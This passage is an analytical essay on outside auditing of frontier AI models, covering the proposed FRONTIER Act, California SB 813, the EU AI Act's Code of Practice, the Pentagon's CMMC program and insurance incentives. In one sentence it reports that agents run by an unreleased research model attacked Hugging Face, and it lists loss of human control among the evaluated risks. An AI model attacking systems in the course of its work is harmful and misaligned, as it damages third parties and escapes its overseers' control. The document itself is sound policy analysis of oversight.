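The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. News reports often leave out the word "mitigation". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as Illinois does.

This test is weaker than it may appear. The model in the earlier example, with its expected loss of $100 million, would pass if its anticipated benefits were worth $500 million, even if a $12 million safeguard could remove $30 million of that loss. A stricter standard would require every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs.

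The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count or how to estimate them. A developer knows the most about what its model could do for customers and has an incentive to be optimistic. An IVO staffed by experts on biological weapons may have little basis for disputing the developer's forecast of new medicines or higher productivity.

### How the government would license IVOs

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its proposed tests, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for getting problems fixed. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

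The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if it misled the government in its plan, seriously departed from that plan, lost its independence or failed to keep up with the technology. An IVO would also lose its license if the models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. That exception would give an IVO good reason to put its criticisms in writing.

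The developer would choose its own IVO. The bill doesn't specify who pays, but a company that hires a firm normally pays it. The licensing rules must cover conflicts of interest and funding, so the Under Secretary might restrict these payments.

An IVO would have better access than an Illinois auditor. The developer would have to give it timely access to staff, systems, and unredacted documents, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limits on what it could examine. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before the government saw it. The developer could redact the public version, but federal officials could read the original.

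Once the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on the work, a very large developer would have up to a year to hire an IVO. The bill sets no deadline for that first license, so a slow or unwilling official could delay the scheme indefinitely.

### What would follow a bad report

If an IVO found serious weaknesses, the bill would set this timetable:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations.
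2. Within another 7 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. By day 30, the developer sends the main findings and that opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The bill itself does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations or hold back its model, though the Under Secretary's rules could require corrections in some circumstances. Until they do, a developer could reply on time, admit that it planned to do too little and keep selling the model. It would risk bad publicity and give future opponents in court strong evidence, so an unfavorable report would still raise K, the expected cost of leaks and damaging findings.

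Refusing the review altogether could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, while a first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million.

The government would get much stronger powers if a catastrophic risk were "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

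The bill leaves a large gap between a recommendation and an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked Congress for more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. For example, the government could be allowed to set a deadline for a specific repair.

### What changed after the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published a much longer proposal, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. That draft already included private verifiers, with audits twice a year and legal protection for the verifiers. It gave the federal government no veto over a model's release, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, so the emergency orders are an important addition.

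The draft put CAISI, the federal testing center, in charge of the verifiers. It authorized $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The July bill puts the new Under Secretary in charge instead and authorizes no specific sum for the work.

The treatment of state laws also changed. The draft would have blocked state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The July bill's block has no end date but is narrower, covering only new state duties on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws as the block's targets.

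The bill sets no delayed start date for the ban, but it would give large developers a year to publish frameworks under the federal rules. California's requirement to publish a framework could therefore lapse up to a year before the federal requirement took effect. Victims could still sue under state laws that do not single out AI developers, because the bill leaves those laws in place.

### The state versions

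California's SB 813 was much bolder in its early form, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes. It would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed that presumption, and Governor Newsom signed a rewritten version of the bill on September 9, 2026, though AI Frontiers' essay treats the bill as a failure.

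The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is closer to an accreditation scheme for auditors. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. The law sets no safety goal for AI models and does not require anyone to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

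AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Buyers will be able to look up auditors there, which may help developers that want a credible review, but neither law does much about the harder problem of developers that don't want one.

AI Frontiers' essay describes measures in two more states. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

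| Measure | What it sets up | What approval does for a developer in court |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compulsory assessment of very large developers | No special protection |
| California SB 813, early version | Certification of AI models by approved private bodies | The court presumes reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise |
| California SB 813, as signed | Designated IVOs that nobody has to hire | An audit that follows an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive |
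| Connecticut pilot | Up to five approved IVOs | Certification helps but does not protect completely |
| Virginia study | Research only | None |

The FRONTIER Act would probably leave the signed version of SB 813 in force, because the Act blocks new duties on developers and SB 813 imposes none. States could then still reward developers for outside review of catastrophic risks but could no longer require it.

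### How help in court can reduce care

A reward for certification can lead a developer to buy a review it would otherwise refuse. But if the reward protects the developer from lawsuits, it also lowers s, the share of the harm that the developer bears, which weakens the developer's reason to take other precautions.

Take the developer from the earlier example, with an expected harm of $100 million and an s of 10%. Suppose it can halve the risk with a precaution that costs $2 million. It can also get a certificate through a shallow review, which costs $1.5 million and lowers the risk by 3%. The figures are invented, and the table gives the developer's cheapest choice for different amounts of legal protection:

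| What the certificate does | Developer's cheapest choice | Cost to the developer, with expected liability | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers s to 9% | Precaution only | $7 million | $50 million |
| Lowers s to 5% | Precaution and certificate | $5.9 million | $48.5 million |
| Lowers s to zero | Certificate only | $1.5 million | $97 million |

In this example, the developer won't buy a certificate that gives it only a little protection from liability. If the certificate gives complete protection, the developer has no reason to take the precaution, and expected harm almost doubles. Certification reduces harm only if the developer remains liable for between about 4% and 7% of the damage.

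No legislator could calculate that range for real models. A more thorough review would also prevent more of the damage, which would make the shield less harmful. Still, the example helps explain why California's decision to drop the presumption matters. Under the signed law, a court can give a shallow audit little weight, so a developer can't rely on the certificate alone. For the same reason, the law may not persuade many developers to buy an audit.

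### Whether developers should hire their own referees

The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, which would give the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Good evidence supports this objection, since auditors in Gujarat whose clients chose and paid them often reported what those clients wanted.

Fathom's statement on the FRONTIER Act doesn't discuss who pays, but it responds to the objection by arguing that the government can revoke a license when a verifier's work fails in practice, and that competition encourages verifiers to improve their methods. Fathom has an interest in this answer because it wrote model legislation for the approach and was the source of SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

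The threat of losing its license is less likely to deter a verifier that has few clients. Suppose a verifier has five equally valuable clients and would lose one of them by giving an honest but unfavorable report. A lenient report would keep all five unless the government found out and revoked the license, so leniency pays if the chance of revocation is below 20%. A verifier with only one client would lose all its business by being honest, so even a high chance of revocation might not deter it. Few developers would be large enough to need an IVO, so most IVOs would have few clients.

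Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but disasters are too rare to show which verifiers are good. Suppose ten models each start with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 7% if a thorough verifier lowers each model's risk by 30%, and about 9% if a careless one lowers it by only 3%. If none of the ten caused a disaster, the government would learn almost nothing about which verifier to keep.

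A better check in the bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. Frequent, unannounced checks by a second IVO would make leniency much riskier, but the bill leaves them to the Under Secretary's discretion.

The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's willful misconduct caused it. Without some protection, few small organizations would accept work that could expose them to a $10 billion claim. But with this protection, the main penalty for careless work is that an IVO could lose its license.

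The essay's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. A developer might still choose its insurer, but an insurer that approved a careless developer too easily would have to pay claims with its own capital. This is an advantage over an IVO with legal immunity, although an insurer has little reason to worry about damage beyond its policy limit.

Congress could also keep the IVOs but have the Under Secretary assign one to each developer. A verifier would then no longer risk losing its client by reporting honestly. The government would have to match verifiers to developers, and supporters of a competitive market might object that verifiers would have less reason to improve. Given the evidence from Gujarat, independent assignment seems worth these drawbacks.

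### Support in Congress and among developers

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supports the bill's proposal for independent audits of the largest developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. A spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the whole bill, so its support for audits doesn't commit it to the emergency orders or the limits on state laws.

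Like the Illinois law, the bill would also require reviews of OpenAI's largest American rivals, which gives the company a commercial reason to support it. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements that month.

Other large developers may support the same part of the bill. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached*). He did not name the companies. Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, but that does not mean it supports a verifier that can call a company's promises inadequate.

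Saxena reports that limits on state laws have drawn the most opposition to the wider package. A safety group also said the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The House referred the FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space and Technology Committee, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the parts of the package could form a single bill ready for a floor vote in December. Congress had not passed the Act by early December. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

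## The European Union's rule on external evaluation

While the FRONTIER Act is still in committee, the European Union has binding rules for developers of the most capable AI models. Since August 2025, Article 55 of its AI Act has required them to evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 55 doesn't require outsiders to evaluate the models. The rule on external evaluation comes from a voluntary document, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act.

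### How the Act and the Code fit together

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning frontier models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

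The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, and the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the Act.

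OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers outside evaluation. Meta declined, and the Commission's list from September 2026 includes neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta could therefore argue that its own tests satisfy Article 55.

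### When signatories need outside evaluators

Before releasing a model, a signatory must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; help with large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. For each one, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model in addition to the company's own staff, unless an exception applies.

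The company must give these evaluators:

- access that is adequate for the test, including where appropriate the chain of thought, the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant information, such as training data and past test results
- enough time, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases
- enough computing power and engineering support.

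The company must not store or analyze evaluators' inputs or the model's responses without the evaluators' permission. Evaluators must not depend on the company financially, and the company must not control their conclusions. The Code doesn't specify whether a large fee counts as financial dependence. According to the European Commission, its AI Office, which enforces these rules, has asked experts to help define independence and qualifications.

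The Decoder reported that an early draft of the Code called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as a possible tester. The final rule lets the company choose its evaluator. It exempts a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and a company that searched for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one.

After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards. It must not sue them or suspend their accounts if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbor that researchers asked for in 2024. Only the "similarly safe" exception applies to this duty, so a company can't avoid it by reporting that it searched for evaluators and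 found none.

### An example of a developer seeking an exception

Suppose a signatory released a large model, Alpha, in March and plans to release a cheaper one, Beta, on October 1. Its own quick tests give these invented scores:

| Risk | Alpha | Beta | Can Beta count as similarly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 61% | 58% | Possibly |
| Cyberattacks | 40% | 52% | Almost certainly not |

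The developer must make its case separately for each risk. To avoid an outside evaluation of biological risk, it would have to show the AI Office that:

1. Alpha was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or went through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable and that the AI Office has received.
2. The developer knows enough about Alpha's design and behavior, which the Code assumes for a company's own models.
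3. Nothing else suggests that Alpha's risks are unacceptable.
4. Beta creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
5. Beta scores no higher than Alpha on relevant up-to-date tests, apart from negligible errors or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
6. No other known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker filter, would materially raise the risk.

The developer must also leave a margin for measurement error. Beta might meet these conditions for biological weapons, but its 12-point gain in cyberattack ability is hard to call small.

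For the cyber risk, the developer would have to find an outside evaluator or show that it had tried. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must also promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the search takes 20 business days and the test another 20, the developer has to open the call by early August. If it still appoints nobody, it must justify this in its report to the AI Office, and treat the cyber risk as more uncertain when deciding whether to release Beta.

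A developer could exploit this second exception. The Code sets no minimum fee, for example, so the developer could offer too little, attract no good candidates and report a failed search. The AI Office could reject that explanation, but the developer needn't submit the report until release day, and the Office can allow a further 15 business days. Customers may therefore already be using Beta by the time the Office objects.

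The two exceptions can also combine. If Alpha had no outside evaluation because the developer's search for evaluators failed, the developer could still use it as the safe model to compare Beta against. The developer might then have released both models without outside testing for biological risk.

The "similarly safe" exception should matter less for a new flagship model. Developers usually release such a model because it can do more than the last one, so its scores will tend to disqualify it. The exception is more useful for cheaper versions and minor updates, for which a full outside evaluation may add little.

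Even where no exception applies, the rule doesn't require outside evaluators while a model is still in development. A company must carry out the full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but it can use lighter tests during development. An unreleased research model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the rule would probably not have required an outside evaluation before the attack.

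### Outside review of security

The Code's rule on outside security review is much weaker. It calls for regular independent reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company judges its own expertise. A company that releases a model without an outside evaluator must explain why to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't require a separate explanation for skipping an outside security review. The company must still describe its defenses and how they meet its security goal.

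That security goal has to cover, among others, attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company may be wrong to trust its own team to judge whether the defenses would hold, because a team that has overlooked a weakness is also likely to overestimate its expertise.

A company can avoid the review in two other ways. It may replace any listed security measure with an alternative that achieves the same purpose, if it justifies the change. The security rules also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

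### What signatories have disclosed

Companies send their full reports to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared what developers had disclosed by November 2025 with the Code's rules. Much of this came from the companies' answers to a survey:

| Signatory and model | Outside evaluators | Longest access before release | Who controlled publication |
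|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Not given | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organizations | Two to three weeks | Evaluators, with prior approval for findings from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Google DeepMind staff wrote the reports |
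| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |

OpenAI's longest test was shorter than the Code's 20 business days (about four weeks). This doesn't prove a violation, because the Code gives that figure only as an example of suitable time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were already on sale when the Act's duties began in August 2025, so their tests provide little evidence about the Code's effect.

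External testing and review have increased since then, but it is hard to attribute this to the Code, because the White House Accord and the summer's incidents also pressured developers. In July 2026, almost a year after the duties began, some testers still had only days to test new models. No public figures show how often signatories have relied on either exception.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

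The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A fine of this size could change the release decision. The developer in the earlier example would have lost $9 million by buying a review. If it had $20 billion in yearly revenue, its maximum fine would be $600 million. If skipping the review carried a 1.5% chance of that fine, the expected loss would cancel the $9 million advantage. But the fine is for breaking the Act, and Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators. The Commission would probably have to prove that the company's evaluations were inadequate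 without them.

Under Article 92, quoted by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission may also evaluate a model itself when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts for this, so the developer would not choose its own examiners. A regulation on how to select these experts and how companies must provide access took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

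The Commission may lack the staff to do this often. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The Code's drafters had supported a safety unit of 100.

On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in Europe. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies received them. Most of the questions concerned copyright and training data, but some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

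In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the AI Office's information requests. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

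*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including how they had changed their security and safety practices. By early December it had not announced any model evaluations or fines under these powers. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but the delay may also be political. After the EU fined Google under another law, President Trump had threatened that Europe would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

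### A duty or an expectation

A signatory with a clearly more capable model must arrange outside evaluation or justify its absence to a regulator that can investigate. This duty is weak as long as the regulator learns of a failed search for evaluators only when it is too late to help. Outside security review is only expected, since a company can skip it if it trusts its own staff.

The best argument for the exceptions is that qualified evaluators are scarce. Without the second exception, a company that couldn't find one would have to hold back its model or hire someone unqualified, whose favorable report might be falsely reassuring. A strict rule might also lead more companies to refuse to sign, as Meta did.

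But the shortage may not be severe enough to justify many exemptions. Suppose ten companies each release four models a year that need outside evaluation for all four risks, and each evaluation takes three people one month. That is 160 evaluations a year, or work for 40 full-time people, and the field has a few hundred people. Releases may come close together, though, so some companies would search in good faith and find no one available. Each exemption would also cost evaluators a client, which would prolong the shortage.

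In the open letter that Uuk describes, several research and advocacy groups object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. To check a company's claim that it searched for evaluators and found none, the AI Office could start by requiring the company to report the failed search several weeks before release. The Office could then check what fee and access the company had offered, and suggest evaluators the company had missed.

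## Customers, insurers and courts as sources of demand

The EU depends on a regulator to notice when a developer avoids outside evaluation. Customers, insurers and courts can also make a review worth buying, because customers can refuse to buy, insurers can raise premiums and courts can award damages. In the inequality that describes a release decision, customer demand raises B, the gain in sales and trust. Insurers and courts mostly affect s, the share of the harm that the developer bears.

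The US Department of Defense has tried to use its buying power to make many contractors replace cybersecurity self-assessments with outside assessments. It suspended this part of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in July 2026.

### Why the Pentagon stopped relying on self-assessment

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, and many of them keep sensitive material on their own computers. Since 2016, it has required contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, to follow 110 security rules. It mostly took their word that they complied. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow the rules, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. In 2020, the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC),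 mainly to check compliance with existing rules.

In a later case, the Alabama contractor LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144 over allegations that it had billed the Navy while failing to meet the security requirements for almost four years. Government assessors had scored it at −170 on a scale from −203 to 110, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026).

The program has three levels:

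| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defense-related, an accredited private firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 110, plus 24 against highly skilled attackers | Government assessors, every three years |

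At Levels 2 and 3, the company must also affirm every year that it still complies.

The Cyber AB, a private body with a no-cost contract from the Pentagon, accredits the firms that carry out CMMC assessments. A firm must meet 12 requirements before it can start work, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025). Government assessors also examine the firm's own computer systems. Contractors hire their assessors on a private market, so an assessor has some reason to be lenient, as auditors in Gujarat had. But CMMC assessors work from a detailed list of requirements, which Illinois's AI auditors will not have.

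### Cost, timetable and the shortage of assessors

The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The total cost is much higher, because most companies have to improve their security to pass. Secureframe reports a Small Business Administration estimate of $593,800 for a company that needs outside certification and $388,600 for one that assesses itself. On those figures, a company would still face about two-thirds of the cost without an outside assessor.

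CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025, starting with self-assessments. Outside assessment was to become standard a year later for new contracts involving defense-related information, and the whole program was to be in place by November 2028. On July 13, 2026, the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended everything after the first phase. It announced a 60-day review in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

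The suspension memo cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" as reasons, as quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026). In September, another memo directed contracting officers to remove outside assessment requirements from contracts. The pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on November 18, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. One witness said his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems.

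By March 2026, 1,074 contractors held CMMC Level 2 certificates from outside assessors, up from 431 in October 2025. Secureframe's *CMMC Ecosystem by the Numbers* (2026) lists 103 assessment firms and 759 certified assessors. At least 80,000 companies were expected to need Level 2, so about 1% had a certificate.

Secureframe, which sells compliance products, disputes that assessors were scarce. It estimates that they could have handled about 455 assessments in March, when they issued only 178 certificates, and concludes that most contractors were not ready. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* makes the same argument.

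Secureframe's estimate is probably too high. Secureframe assumes each active assessor completes 1.5 assessments a month alone, but also says an assessment usually takes two or three people. With teams of that size, its other assumptions give only about 180 assessments a month. Assessors issued 214 certificates in January, so that figure is too low, and the true capacity was probably between the two.

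There were too few assessors for a fully compulsory program. If 80,000 companies had to renew every three years, they would need about 2,200 assessments a month, almost five times Secureframe's estimate. The number of assessors had risen by 34% in six months, and a firm deadline might have attracted more. Instead, the suspension hurt firms that had hired staff for the program. An AI evaluator deciding whether to recruit for the Illinois audits in 2028 must consider the same risk.

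The cost problem is less relevant to frontier AI because an audit would take a far smaller share of a large frontier developer's revenue than of a small defense supplier's. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers. A supplier that expected to make $500,000 from its defense contracts could afford the $388,600 self-assessment but would lose money if it needed the $593,800 certification.

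### Private customers kept asking

The Pentagon's suspension did not end demand for certificates. Large defense contractors can still require them from their suppliers, whose failures could expose the contractors' own contracts and designs. L3Harris Missile Solutions had asked certain suppliers for proof of certification by July 30, 2026, and warned that it would exclude those that did not qualify. Secureframe notes that the suspension memo did not order large contractors to drop their own requirements.

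In a survey taken that summer, 78.2% of contractors said they were still working towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Among large contractors that hire others, only 23.3% said they were relaxing their requirements, while 39.5% had not decided. Redspin, which ran the survey, also does assessments, and companies committed to certification may have been more likely to reply. Still, the answers suggest that a requirement can outlast the government rule that prompted it, at least for a few months.

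Commercial customers created a similar market without any government program. Before giving a software company its data, a business often asks for a SOC 2 report. The software company can pay for one report and show it to hundreds of customers, which is cheaper than answering each customer's questions separately.

For a SOC 2 report, the company describes its system and the controls that protect it, and an accounting firm examines both. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Every report must cover security, and the company can choose to add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy.

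At an AI company, an auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that the company closed their accounts promptly. The auditor might also confirm that the company encrypts customers' files and limits who can read them. These checks are useful to a customer worried about its own data.

These audit reports are much less informative about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model. The system they describe may not include the computers that hold unreleased weights. Even if it does, the auditor checks the controls the company chose without establishing whether they would stop a state that can bribe an engineer or exploit an unpublished software flaw. The audit criteria also don't cover whether the model helps users build weapons or tries to deceive them.

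CMMC Level 3 is designed to defend against more capable attackers, but it protects only the government's information. Under the definition GAO quotes, controlled unclassified information must come from the government or be created or held on its behalf. A developer could therefore earn the highest certificate for the computers that store Pentagon documents while keeping its commercial model's weights on machines no assessor examined.

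### Making safety review a condition of sale

A government could require outside review of frontier models in its contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommended this in January 2026, with the strictest requirements for health and defense. CAISI's agreements and Executive Order 14409 do not make review a condition of sale.

Federal purchasing rules have also moved towards self-assessment in the related field of data security. A rule proposed in June 2026 would require nearly every federal contractor to protect controlled unclassified information, but Secureframe reports that the rule would accept the contractor's own statement of compliance.

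A purchasing condition is stronger when the developer would lose more profit by refusing it. In the earlier example, a thorough review leaves the developer $9 million worse off. If a government contract requiring the review brings in $50 million at a 10% profit margin, the developer would rather lose the $5 million profit than buy the review. With a $200 million contract at the same margin, it would buy the review to keep the $20 million profit.

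The contract would also have to specify the kind of review. If it required only "independent safety testing", the developer could buy the shallow review for $1.5 million. A requirement for an AAL-2 audit would be harder to satisfy cheaply. The requirement would also have to cover models that the government does not buy.

This approach cannot work on a developer that sells little to the government, and other customers have little influence over a developer that sells little to anyone. Customers also care mainly about their own losses. A hospital has good reason to ask whether a model gives dangerous medical advice or leaks patients' records, but much less reason to pay extra for proof that the model won't help a stranger attack a power grid.

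Governments answer to the public, so they should care more about harm to strangers. But they also buy AI for their own purposes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons shows that a powerful customer may use its influence to oppose a safety restriction as well as to support one.

A required certificate can also become a formality. According to Secureframe, Lockheed Martin lets suppliers skip its cyber risk survey if they report a Level 2 assessment, even one they did themselves. This saves time, but Lockheed learns less about those suppliers than about those that complete the survey.

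The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Relying on such assessments would be a bigger problem in AI. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days. They propose that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings expire when those conditions change. They also suggest automatically monitoring the parts of a system that change quickly.

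### What an insurer would ask for

An insurer has its own money at risk, so it has reason to find out how careful a customer is. It sets a premium to cover the claims it expects to pay, its costs and a profit. The insurer can offer a discount if an outside review convinces it that claims are less likely.

Suppose an insurer agrees to cover everything the developer in the earlier example might owe. The developer's expected liability was $10 million, so with 30% added for the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $13 million. A thorough review would reduce expected claims to $7 million and the premium to $9.1 million. The developer would save $3.9 million, far less than the review's $12 million cost.

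The discount is small because the insurer pays only what the developer would owe, and strangers still bear 90% of the harm. Insurance therefore does little to encourage review unless the developer is liable for a large share of the harm.

Insurance can make a developer less careful. If the insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it will charge both the same premium. A fully insured developer would then save nothing by reducing its risk. Insurers avoid this by asking for evidence of care, leaving policyholders to pay part of each loss, and refusing some applicants.

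Insurers find it difficult to price rare disasters. A record of 20 frontier models without a disaster would be likely if each had a 0.1% chance of causing one, but it would also occur about 36% of the time if each had a 5% chance. For $10 billion of cover, the expected claims on one model would be $10 million at the lower risk and $500 million at the higher. An outside evaluation can narrow this range, but it can't replace the long accident record that car insurers have.

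Losses from AI may also occur at the same time. An insurer might cover 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely have more than 20. If the customers all rely on one model with a hidden flaw, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once. It must hold enough capital to pay those claims, buy cover from other insurers, or set a low limit on each policy.

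Some insurers would rather exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, whichever way they rule. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the customer may assume it is covered while the insurer assumes it isn't, and neither has a reason to pay for a review. A clear exclusion would at least show customers that they need a specialized policy, although some would go without one.

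The same paper recommends that governments buy frontier AI only from companies whose insurance explicitly covers AI risks, under either a general or a specialized policy. Two of its authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurance business that could benefit from such a rule.

### How liability rules change the developer's share

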